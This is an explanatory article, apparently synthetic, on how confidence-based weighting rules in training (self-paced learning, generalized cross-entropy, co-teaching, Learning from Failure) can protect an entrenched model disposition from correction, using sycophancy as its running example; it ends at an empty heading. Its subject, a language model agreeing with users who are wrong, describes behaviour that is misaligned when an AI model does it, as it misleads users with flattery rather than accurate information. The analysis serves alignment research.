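# Letting a Model's Own Confidence Decide How Strongly Alignment Training Corrects It

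## How a training update is divided among examples, and what counts as confidence

Confidence-based weighting is a group of machine-learning techniques that use a model's own probabilities to decide how strongly each training example changes it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these techniques at several stages of training, usually to limit the damage from faulty data or to avoid wasting effort on examples that teach little. They could cause a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because several of them give little weight to examples to which the model assigns a low probability. A model with a firmly established bad habit assigns a low probability to the correction of that habit, so the habit might survive training largely intact. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with a user who is wrong, is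 a good test case.

### Models, policies and the stages of training

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network produces a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is its logit, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. To write an answer, the software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy when discussing a model in training.

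Pretraining, the first and largest stage, fits the model to a huge body of text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about senators, executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into one that answers questions.

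Lambert describes three methods for doing so. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected by a person or another model. Its classical form first uses these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The policy (the model being trained) then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The third method, a newer kind of reinforcement learning, replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, such as mathematical results.

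*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Both DPO and the classical form keep a reference model for comparison, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood when the stage began. A coefficient called beta sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference model (a larger beta means a stronger tie). The tie exists because a reward model is accurate only on answers of the kind it was fitted to, and because a policy without the tie can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

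### What ordinary training does with a confident mistake

Suppose a user tells a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model can either agree or correct the user, and the training data contain the correction. For simplicity, assume that these are the only two answers and that each is a single token. The target probability, p, is the probability the model gives to the token in the data, which here is the correction. We can compare three versions of the model, with p at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When p is 0.001, the model agrees with the user 999 times in a thousand. Agreement is then an entrenched disposition, meaning a behaviour the model is much more likely to produce than the alternative in the training data.

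Supervised fine-tuning normally minimizes the negative log-likelihood, −log p, summed over the tokens of the demonstration. The derivative of −log p with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the token in the data and, for any other token, that token's own probability. *ProFit* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens to train on, starts from this formula. Training moves the logits against the derivative, so it raises the correction's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 in the three versions. It lowers every competing token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also notes. Agreement is the only competitor in the example, so training pushes its logit down exactly as hard as it pushes the correction's up.

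Ordinary training corrects the model most strongly where it is most confidently wrong, but the strength of the correction has a ceiling. When the probability p of the correct answer falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the correction becomes only 11 percent stronger, while the gap between the two logits, which training has to close, grows from 2.2 to 6.9. Confident errors therefore take longer to correct, even under a rule that does nothing to protect them.

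An answer usually has many tokens, and training updates the model on each one separately. Most of the update comes from the tokens where a correction diverges from an answer that agrees with the user, typically the first few words. After "Actually, the capital is", a model that has learned Australia's capital already gives "Canberra" a high probability, so that token contributes little.

The push depends on the loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies losses of the form f(p), where f falls as p rises, and shows that the push on the target's logit is −f′(p) · p · (1 − p). For the family (1 − p^α)/α, the push is p^α(1 − p). As α approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary log-likelihood loss and the push becomes 1 − p. At α = 1, the loss is 1 − p and the push is p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.000999 for the three versions of the Sydney model. This reverses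 the order under log-likelihood, so the model most in need of correction gets about a ninetieth of the update that the mildest case gets.

Li and colleagues call a loss prior-averse if most of the update weight, the factor that sets how strongly a token changes the model, goes to tokens the model finds unlikely, and prior-leaning if most of it goes to tokens the model already finds fairly likely. A training rule is self-shielding when the push to correct a behaviour shrinks as the model's prior probability for that behaviour grows. The term describes only the arithmetic, not any intent by the model. The loss 1 − p is self-shielding but log-likelihood training is not, so one has to check each rule individually.

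### Four quantities that go by the name of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, and a rule based on one may protect a habit from correction when a rule based on another would not. One of these quantities, target probability, depends on the data as much as on the model. It is high when the model already favours the token in the demonstration and low otherwise, whatever the reason.

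Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the whole vocabulary, measures how spread out a prediction is and does not depend on which token the data contain. If a target token has a probability of 0.001 because a thousand tokens share the probability equally, the entropy is about 6.9 and the model has no real preference. In the Sydney example, the target probability is the same, but the entropy is 0.008 because nearly all the probability is on agreement. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call low target probability combined with low entropy a confident conflict, and argue that target probability alone cannot distinguish it from uncertainty.

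In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues divide the policy's probability for an answer by the reference model's, and treat beta times the logarithm of this ratio as an implicit reward. They weight each preference pair by σ(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the preferred answer), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ratio measures how much the policy's probability for an answer has changed since the start of the stage. On the first step the policy and reference are identical and every ratio is 1, so a pair whose preferred answer is the correction gets a weight of one half, whether the correction's probability starts at 0.1 or at 0.001.

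The last measure of confidence is the model's average certainty about its own output. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages the result over the answer the model has written, so the formula uses no tokens from a demonstration. This score, called self-certainty, was designed for picking the best of many sampled answers. On competition mathematics problems, with 64 samples per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correct answers scored higher on average than incorrect ones. Researchers have since used self-certainty as a training signal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) lists it, along with low entropy, among the reinforcement learning rewards that need no outside judge.

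The Sydney example gives these values at the start of training, in natural logarithms and with a vocabulary of two:

| Target probability (correction) | Push under log-likelihood | Entropy | Log of policy-to-reference ratio | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0 | 2.76 |

Entropy and self-certainty don't distinguish a strong bad habit from a strong good one. Both would stay the same if the two answers swapped probabilities and the model corrected the user 999 times in a thousand.

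### Why probability is not accuracy

Rules that discount improbable targets assume that a model's probabilities carry information about what is right. The relevant property is calibration. Under the usual definition, given in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a classifier that is 80 percent confident on a set of inputs should be correct on 80 percent of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.

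Both groups trace calibration in language models to log-likelihood training. If a model gave 70 percent probability to answers that were right only 60 percent of the time, lowering those probabilities a little would reduce the loss, and a long pretraining run would probably make this easy correction. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-trained models and models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably well calibrated.

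Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, the gap averaged 0.163 over seven tasks. Further log-likelihood fine-tuning on suitable data reduced it to 0.034, whereas more reinforcement learning, or DPO, made the model's confidence less reliable. Reward models may contribute to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which they often favoured high-confidence responses whether or not these were correct. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually start from a model that has already had some post-training, so its confidence may already be distorted when a weighting rule first uses it.

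Even good calibration would not make a model's confidence a reliable sign of a good answer. A pretrained model's probabilities follow how often statements appear in text, and text contains mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. By the same reasoning, a model perfectly calibrated to conversations in which people humour one another could be thoroughly sycophantic.

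Calibration is also an average over a whole set of questions. Developers who collect corrections often look for prompts that the model gets wrong. On those prompts, a 0.999 probability for agreement is wrong every time, even if it is well calibrated on other prompts.

### Four premises, and the case for discounting improbable targets

For confidence-based weighting to protect a bad disposition, four things have to be true together:

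1. The model holds the disposition with high probability.
2. The training rule lowers the update weight where the model's prediction conflicts with the data.
3. The training data do contain the correction.
4. Neither longer training nor generalization from other examples makes up for the lost weight.

How firmly models hold to sycophantic answers has to be measured, but the effect of lowering the weight is easier to determine. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) derives the distribution toward which any given loss drives the model. If a rule multiplies the log-likelihood by a weight w between 0 and 1, that distribution is a mixture in which a share w goes to the token in the data and the remaining 1 − w goes to the model's own current prediction. The second share generates no gradient and so provides what the paper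 calls "no corrective supervision". For the Sydney model at p = 0.001, setting w equal to the target probability drives the correction toward a probability of about 0.002, whereas ordinary fine-tuning drives it toward 1.

A failure to learn a correction counts as shielding only if the training data contains that correction. If the correction never appears, the problem is a gap in coverage, which no weighting rule can fix. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training answers, so a correction with probability 0.001 appears about once in a thousand attempts.

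The premise about lost weight is probably the most doubtful of the four, because even a tiny weight is above zero and its effect adds up with repetition. The amount of repetition needed can be roughly calculated if each step is assumed to move the two logits directly, by 0.01 times the push. When the correction starts at a probability of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, log-likelihood training brings it to even odds after roughly 150, 280 or 400 steps, respectively. The loss 1 − p takes about 660, 5,400 or 51,000 steps. Fine-tuning runs usually pass over their data only a few times, so repetition alone looks like a poor remedy when the correction starts out very unlikely.

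Because all examples share the same network, training on corrections that are only mildly improbable under the model may make it more likely to disagree with users in general, including in cases where the direct update is negligible. But this spillover isn't guaranteed to help. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which training that lowers an answer's probability, as preference methods do with rejected answers, moves most of the lost probability to whichever output was already most likely. If the rejected answer in a pair is clumsy flattery that the model would seldom write, its probability may go to the smoother flattery that the model is already likely to write.

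However, there is a substantial case for discounting improbable targets, because many are bad labels or only one of several good options. A correction can open with "Actually", "Not quite" or "No", so a model that is well disposed to correct the user may still give each a low probability. *ProFit* argues that standard fine-tuning suppresses every token except the one in the reference answer, including valid paraphrases. Diao and colleagues report that forcing a model to fit confident conflicts erodes its other abilities. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already strong in mathematics, on written solutions, leaving out every token with a probability below 0.2 raised its average score on five benchmarks from 17.0 to 32.0. But on puzzles of a kind absent from pretraining, discounting improbable tokens did worse than ordinary training.

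The dispute therefore depends on what a low target probability means in a given case. Xie and colleagues observe that it may reflect an uncertain label or something the model has not yet learned, and that a weight based on the model's own prediction treats both the same way. Li and colleagues concede that predicted probability does not always match real capability, citing confident hallucinations as an example. Diao and colleagues illustrate a harmful conflict with a demonstration that labels a ball a "truncated icosahedron". A demonstration that corrects the claim about Sydney can have the same target probability and entropy, in which case any rule that uses only those two numbers will give both demonstrations the same weight.

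## Self-paced learning: training first on what the model already fits

Self-paced learning, a method from 2010, discounts improbable targets by leaving them out until late in training. It grew out of curriculum learning, which presents training examples from easy to hard. A curriculum needs someone to decide which examples are easy, and what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller used the model's own loss to measure difficulty instead. They wanted to train models with hidden variables, such as the position of the car in a photograph labelled only "car", rather than to handle bad labels. The standard algorithms for such models often get stuck in poor solutions.

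### Selecting examples by their loss

The method minimizes one expression over two sets of unknowns. These are the model's parameters, w, and a switch for each example, vᵢ, which is either 0 or 1:

r(w) + Σ vᵢ fᵢ(w) − λ Σ vᵢ

Here fᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, r(w) is a general penalty on the parameters, and λ is a threshold, which Kumar and colleagues write as 1/K. Switching on example i changes the expression by fᵢ − λ, so for given parameters the best choice is vᵢ = 1 if the loss is below λ and vᵢ = 0 if it is above. The algorithm alternates between setting the switches and refitting the model to the examples that are on, raising λ as it goes. In the experiments, λ started high enough to include more than half the examples and grew by a factor of 1.3 per round until all were included.

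Take five examples with log-likelihood losses, the last of which is the Sydney correction:

| Target probability | Loss | At λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | in | in |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | in | in |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | out | in |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | out | in |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | out | out |

If λ starts at 1 and the losses stay fixed, the example with a probability of 0.1 enters after four increases and the Sydney correction after eight. In practice the losses change, because all the examples share the same parameters. Training on the easy examples can lower an excluded example's loss below the threshold or raise it further above.

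Kumar and colleagues compared self-paced learning with the standard algorithm on four tasks. One task was to work out which nouns in a document refer to the same thing. Self-paced learning reached a significantly better value of the training objective in 11 of 40 runs and a worse one in one run. Another task was to classify DNA sequences by whether they bind to a given protein. The two methods' test errors differed by less than one percentage point for four of the five proteins. For the fifth, the standard algorithm got stuck, and self-paced learning reduced the error from 35.4 to 30.8 percent.

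Self-paced learning is still used, now mostly to guard against bad data. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for code on datasets in which some harmless functions are labelled "vulnerable". They score an example's difficulty from the model's confidence and whether its prediction matches the label. A confident match scores 0.05, and an equally confident mismatch scores 0.95. With two classes, the score equals one minus the probability the model gives to the labelled class, so the examples where the model most confidently disagrees with the label come last in training. Self-paced selection raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.4, 3.6 and 2.0 points on three benchmarks.

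### A loss with a ceiling

*What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (Meng, Zhao and Jiang, 2015) shows that, at a fixed threshold λ, the alternation minimizes the sum of min(fᵢ, λ), which is the ordinary loss with each example's contribution capped at λ. This capped loss is the running total of an example's weight as its loss grows from zero. The weight is 1 until the loss reaches λ, so the total equals the loss up to that point. After that the weight is 0, so the total stays at λ. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (Ma, Liu and Meng, 2017) proves that the procedure converges to critical points of this capped objective under mild conditions.

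The curve is flat above the cap, so an example there does not push the model at all. With λ = 3, the push on the Sydney correction is 0.9 when its probability is 0.1 and zero when its probability is 0.01 or 0.001. The rule is therefore self-shielding at a fixed threshold, with the push dropping abruptly to zero. Repeating the example could make up for a tiny weight, but not for a weight of zero.

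Some versions are softer, such as one that Meng and colleagues derive from a logarithmic penalty. When the loss f is above the threshold, the weight is (1 + αλ)/(1 + αf), which shrinks as f grows but never reaches zero. With α and λ both at 1, the push on the correction is about 0.55 when its probability is 0.1 and 0.25 when it is 0.001. This is still self-shielding, but the drop is far smaller than the ninetyfold drop under the loss 1 − p.

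Whether the cap helps or harms depends on which examples have losses above it. Suppose that a user makes a factual claim in each of 100 training conversations, that the reference answer agrees in 90 and disagrees in ten, and that the model hasn't learned to tell the two kinds apart. It agrees 90 percent of the time, so its loss is 0.105 on each agreement and 2.3 on each disagreement. A cap of 1 removes the ten disagreements. Refitting to the other 90 conversations then drives agreement toward 100 percent, which raises the loss on the ten further. Removing them is what a developer would want if they were labelling errors, but if they were the only conversations in which the user was wrong, the model has no examples left that could teach it to notice a user's mistake.

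The rule works well on random labelling errors because they have no pattern. A network can fit them only by memorizing each one, which happens late in training, so their losses stay high for a while. Correctly labelled minority examples do have a pattern, but their losses can be just as high if the model first learns a shortcut that works for the majority. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) studied image classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, a feature that usually goes with the right class but doesn't define it. Images with low loss tended to contain the cue, and misclassified images with very high loss probably belonged to the minority without it. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) found that the minority's share grew as the selection narrowed to higher losses. Both papers use loss to find minority examples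 and train on them, whereas a capped loss would discard many of the same examples. According to *Self-Filtering* (2022), correct examples near the boundary between two classes also risk being discarded, because their losses are as large as those of mislabelled ones.

Training on high-loss examples has the opposite weakness. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) examined methods that train a classifier, collect its errors and retrain on them. As label noise increased, mislabelled majority examples filled the error set and outnumbered the true minority examples. Loss alone doesn't separate mislabelled examples from minority ones, whether a method favours low or high loss.

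Meng and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained detectors for 239 concepts on 91,223 YouTube videos, using labels taken automatically from titles and descriptions. Plain self-paced learning scored 0.414 in mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks the whole collection, compared with 0.469 for training on everything at once. On the top five videos per concept, self-paced learning was slightly ahead, at 0.793 to 0.782. This pattern would fit detectors that had learned the typical cases well and the unusual ones badly, although the paper doesn't test this explanation. Mean average precision rose to 0.533 when the selection was also constrained by a ranking of video topics by their closeness to the concept. That ranking came from the text around the videos, not from the detector's losses.

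### Selection that feeds on itself

In the example of the 100 conversations, each round of selection made the next more lopsided. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes the same mechanism in image classifiers trained on noisy labels. A network that selects its own small-loss examples will select some mislabeled ones, and training on them lowers their loss further, so the error accumulates. The paper's remedy is to train two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects its smallest-loss examples, and the other network trains on them. The two start from different random parameters, so they should make different mistakes.

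They tested this by corrupting the labels of standard image collections in two ways. "Random" noise moves a label to any other class with equal chance, while "paired" noise always moves it to the same neighbouring class. The single-network method in the comparison is a self-paced version of an earlier system, MentorNet. The figures are test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten of 200 passes through the data:

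| Images and noise | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% paired | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% paired | 31.99 | 31.60 | 34.81 |

With heavy random noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a single network that selected its own training examples gained 22 points over ordinary training, and a second network added only three more. With paired noise, self-selection gained less than nine points, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it gained nothing. Selecting examples by small loss works much less well when the errors follow a pattern. The analogy with sycophancy is loose, because here the pattern is in the labels and the networks start with no habits. Even so, paired noise seems closer to an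 entrenched disposition than random noise does.

The spiral is easier to see in pseudo-labelling, where a network trained on a few labelled examples labels the rest itself and then trains on its own answers. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term confirmation bias for overfitting to the wrong labels that result. With 500 true labels on CIFAR-10, the plain method ended with an error of 52.44 percent, and the network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply during training. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence, reduced the error to 32.10 percent. Putting at least 16 truly labelled images into every batch of 100, where chance would have supplied about one, reduced it to 35.08 percent on its own and to 13.68 percent when combined with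 mixup. With 4,000 true labels the plain method's error was only 11.40 percent, so the spiral depends heavily on how much outside correction the network receives. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that better pseudo-labels early in training improved the final result, and suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong ones may happen then.

Arazo and colleagues trained on all the network's guesses. Developers more often keep only the confident ones, which should be safer if confident guesses are more often correct. Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko tested this in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2024). They made the labelled sample unrepresentative by favouring examples far from the centre of their class, then ran several selection rules on 13 datasets with nine random seeds each. On a mushroom dataset with 80 labels, a classifier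 that ignored the unlabelled data reached 69.45 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 59.53 percent when predictions with confidence above 0.8 were added to its training data, and to 62.98 percent when confident predictions were added in stages.

Mushrooms was the worst case, and the results varied by seven to ten points between seeds. The fixed threshold of 0.8 beat the classifier that used no pseudo-labels on nine of the 13 datasets and fell more than two points short only on mushrooms. Self-selection often does no harm, but it can do a good deal of harm when the starting model is skewed. Unlike pseudo-labelling, where no true label exists to contradict the model's guess, self-paced learning has the correct label in the training set, but the threshold keeps the model from training on it.

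### Does it matter if every example gets in eventually?

One defence of self-paced learning is that it excludes examples only temporarily. In the original algorithm, the threshold rises until training includes every example, and the last round is ordinary training. Once the Sydney correction is included, it is applied at full strength. From then on, the rule affects only the order in which the model saw the data, so the remaining question is how much that order matters.

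Recent evidence suggests that the order of training examples matters little for language models. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders with random order, using the same number of updates for each. No order had a consistent advantage. On arithmetic problems of 11 or more steps, longer than any in training, reinforcement learning raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 3 percent to 27 percent with random order and 28 percent with easy-to-hard order. However, the study didn't test an order based on the model's own confidence. It defined difficulty as the number of reasoning steps or characters in a problem, and all its training examples were correct.

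*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) did include such orders. It sorted mathematics problems by five measures of difficulty, including how surprising a problem was to the model and how wide the model's margin of confidence was, and tested each order in both directions. The better direction depended on the model's ability, the task's complexity and the measure of difficulty. Easy-first order worked best in *mR3* (2025), a project to train reward models in many languages, but its difficulty ranking came mainly from how often a different model answered correctly.

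Results from pretraining are mixed too. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that ordering matters most in very small models, with 14 to 70 million parameters. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens in several fixed orders. With most of the easy-first orders, the model learned faster at the start but then lost much of its lead. Sorting by perplexity, a measure based on log-likelihood loss, gave strong early gains followed by a noticeable drop. The paper suggests this is because text with high perplexity is often noisy as well as difficult. If so, sorting this way would group corrections that a model finds very improbable with the worst data.

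*Which Samples Should be Learned First* (Zhou and Wu, 2021) helps explain the disagreement. Zhou and Wu argue that the best weight for examples of a given difficulty is the share of them a developer would want divided by their share in the data. Easy-first weighting then suits data with too many hard examples, as under heavy label noise, and hard-first weighting suits data with too many easy ones, which would include conversations where the user is usually right. It can also be best to favour examples of medium difficulty, or both the easiest and the hardest.

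So the defence holds if the threshold rises above the loss of the least probable correction and enough training follows. The least probable corrections need the most steps even under ordinary training, and here training on them would also start last, so a short fine-tuning run might end before the model learns them.

Developers who use the method against bad labels also have a reason never to raise the threshold enough to admit every example, since the network would then memorize the errors. Meng and colleagues stopped raising theirs after about 100 iterations. Co-teaching works in the opposite direction, training on every example at first and reducing the share it keeps to one minus the noise rate over ten passes. Han and colleagues assumed the noise rate was known. With 45 percent noise, the method ends up excluding the 45 percent of examples with the largest losses, though an example can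 return if its loss falls relative to the others.

### Errors that both networks share

Having a second network select the training examples helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, measured the distance between the outputs of two co-taught networks and found that it shrank during training, until the pair behaved much like one network selecting for itself. Their fix, Co-teaching+, first drops every example on which the two networks predict the same class, then has them exchange small-loss examples from what remains. This keeps the networks' outputs different and improved accuracy on noisy data.

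Neither version helps with a mistake that both networks make. If each gives the Sydney correction a probability of 0.001, its loss is 6.9 in both, and neither network will select it for training the other. Co-teaching+ would drop the example even earlier, because both networks make the same prediction. The networks differ early in training mainly because their starting parameters are random, but two language models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint start with the same parameters and therefore the same mistakes.

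The method also relies on the networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that the initial phase without selection must therefore be long enough for the networks to learn the correct labels but short enough that they don't start learning the wrong ones. A pretrained model has no such neutral start, because even at the first step its losses reflect what it learned in pretraining.

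Odonnat and colleagues replaced the classifier's confidence with the agreement among five small classifiers, trained to fit the labelled data while disagreeing as much as possible on other data. On the mushroom data, this raised the accuracy of the 0.8 threshold rule from 59.53 to 71.36 percent. Forced disagreement is a better safeguard than a second network that differs only in its starting point, because it exposes predictions that the labels don't determine. But all five classifiers use the same internal features of one network and must fit the same labels. If most labels reward agreeing with the user, all five can learn to agree with the user.

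The last reply is to spread the selection across groups of examples, using a diversity term that Meng and colleagues describe. With switches of 0 or 1, one form of this term subtracts, for each group, γ times the square root of the number of examples selected from it. Selecting the first example from a group therefore lowers the objective by an extra γ, and selecting the second by only an extra 0.41γ. At λ = 1 and γ = 2, the easiest example in a group is selected if its loss is below 3, and the next if its loss is below about 1.8.

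Much depends on how the groups are drawn. If they are subjects, such as geography and medicine, the easiest examples in each will be conversations in which the user was right, and the corrections will not be selected from any group. If the corrections form a separate group, all with a loss of 6.9, none is selected until γ exceeds 5.9. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) selects examples for group fairness as well as protection against label noise, and reports better accuracy and fairness than the methods it was compared with. It also warns that a poor choice of fairness measure may lead to undesirable results.

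The fixes that worked best added information missing from the model's own losses. Arazo and colleagues used a guaranteed quota of true labels, and the video detectors improved with a ranking drawn from the text around the videos. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, from 2015, generalizes this by combining the model's selection with an instructor's ordering, because it holds that self-paced learning without prior knowledge is prone to overfitting. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to mark the conversations in which the user is wrong and keep them in every batch regardless of their loss. That requires checking the claims in the data, which is the kind of work that selection by loss was meant to avoid.

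## Networks made biased on purpose by favouring confident examples

Developers who want every batch to include conversations in which the user is wrong must first find those conversations. Learning from Failure, a method for image classifiers, looks for pattern-breaking examples automatically. It trains one network to rely as heavily as possible on a misleading cue, and a second to concentrate on the examples the first gets wrong. The first network becomes biased because its loss favours examples it already fits. The method therefore also tests fairly directly how such a loss affects a network's reliance on a misleading cue.

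### A loss built for wrong labels

The loss is generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the target probability and q lies between 0 and 1. This is the family (1 − p^α)/α from the first section, with q in place of α. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed it to protect image classifiers from wrong labels. Its gradient is the ordinary log-likelihood gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example gets less weight when the network assigns its label a lower probability.

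At q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu chose, the push on the Sydney correction is 0.18 when its probability is 0.1, 0.039 at 0.01 and 0.0079 at 0.001. The loss is self-shielding, though less so than the loss 1 − p. By the rough calculation used earlier, raising the correction from these probabilities to even odds takes about 420, 1,900 and 9,200 steps respectively, compared with at most 400 under log-likelihood.

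The loss protects against random errors. With 40 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100 replaced at random, it raised accuracy from 48.2 to 61.8 percent. It did worse against errors with a pattern. When 40 percent of the images in some CIFAR-10 classes carried the label of a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat, it lowered accuracy from 80.1 to 76.7 percent. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network had become confident in the wrong labels.

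### Coloured digits

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, used the same loss for the opposite purpose. They coloured 60,000 images of handwritten digits so that each digit usually had its own colour. The task is to name the digit, so the network should learn shape. But in the version where 99 percent of the images match, colour alone gives the right answer for 59,400 of them. The other 600, the conflicting images, show a digit in another digit's colour.

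Ordinary training on this version gave 50.3 percent accuracy on test images with no link between colour and digit, compared with 96.4 percent after training on images without the link. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading cue, accuracy hardly fell. Nam and colleagues concluded that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real task. In that case, the loss on matching images drops quickly to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rises before it starts to fall.

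The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Both networks, which start from random parameters, receive the same batch of images.
2. The first network takes an update under generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7.
3. The program computes each image's ordinary log-likelihood loss under both networks. The image's weight is the first network's loss divided by the sum of the two.
4. The second network takes an update under the ordinary loss multiplied by this weight.

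A rough calculation shows why the first network ends up biased. Suppose that early in training it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 on each matching image and 0.01 on each conflicting one. Added up over all images, the matching group pushes the network ten times as hard as the conflicting group under ordinary training, and about 230 times as hard under generalized cross-entropy. Later, when the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the conflicting group pushes ten times as hard under ordinary training, but the matching group still pushes 12 times as hard under generalized cross-entropy. The conflicting images therefore outweigh the matching ones much later under generalized cross-entropy, if they ever do.

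The weights then steer the second network towards the exceptions. If the first network gives the digit in a matching image a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.7, the image gets a weight of 0.03. If they give the digit in a conflicting image 0.001 and 0.1, the weight is 0.75. The table shows accuracy on conflicting test images, in percent:

| Matching images in training | Plain training | Corrected network |
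|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.17 | 85.77 |
| 98% | 58.13 | 80.67 |
| 99% | 44.83 | 74.19 |
| 99.5% | 28.15 | 63.49 |

The biased network classified the matching images perfectly, but its accuracy on the conflicting ones was close to the 10 percent expected from guessing randomly among ten digits. The factor p^q seems to be responsible, because when Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with the ordinary loss instead, it learned some shape as well as colour. The second network then scored 44.4 percent on conflicting images, no better than plain training.

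Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, separately tested generalized cross-entropy by training single networks with it on biased data that also contained wrong labels. When 1 percent of digits conflicted with the colour bias and 10 percent of labels were noisy, these networks scored 19.5 percent on an unbiased test set, against 39.2 percent for ordinary training. A network that used only colour would score 10 percent. With 5 percent conflicting digits and 50 percent noise, they scored 73.5 percent against 70.1, a gap within the variation between runs. On small photographs biased by a type of blur or other distortion instead of colour, the two losses differed by about a percentage point at most. The loss can therefore keep a network from learning much from rare exceptions, but not reliably. The network may learn from exceptions once they make up 5 percent of the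 data, although the noise level also changed between the two digit tests.

Conflicting images still have some influence even at 1 percent. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that a network trained with generalized cross-entropy was less biased than one trained with explicit labels for the cue, because it still learned something about the real task from the few conflicting images. To make the first network more biased, they briefly trained several networks and removed the images for which most of these networks gave the target label a low probability. Removing an image gives it a weight of zero instead of a small weight, as a capped loss does.

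### Weighting against confidence

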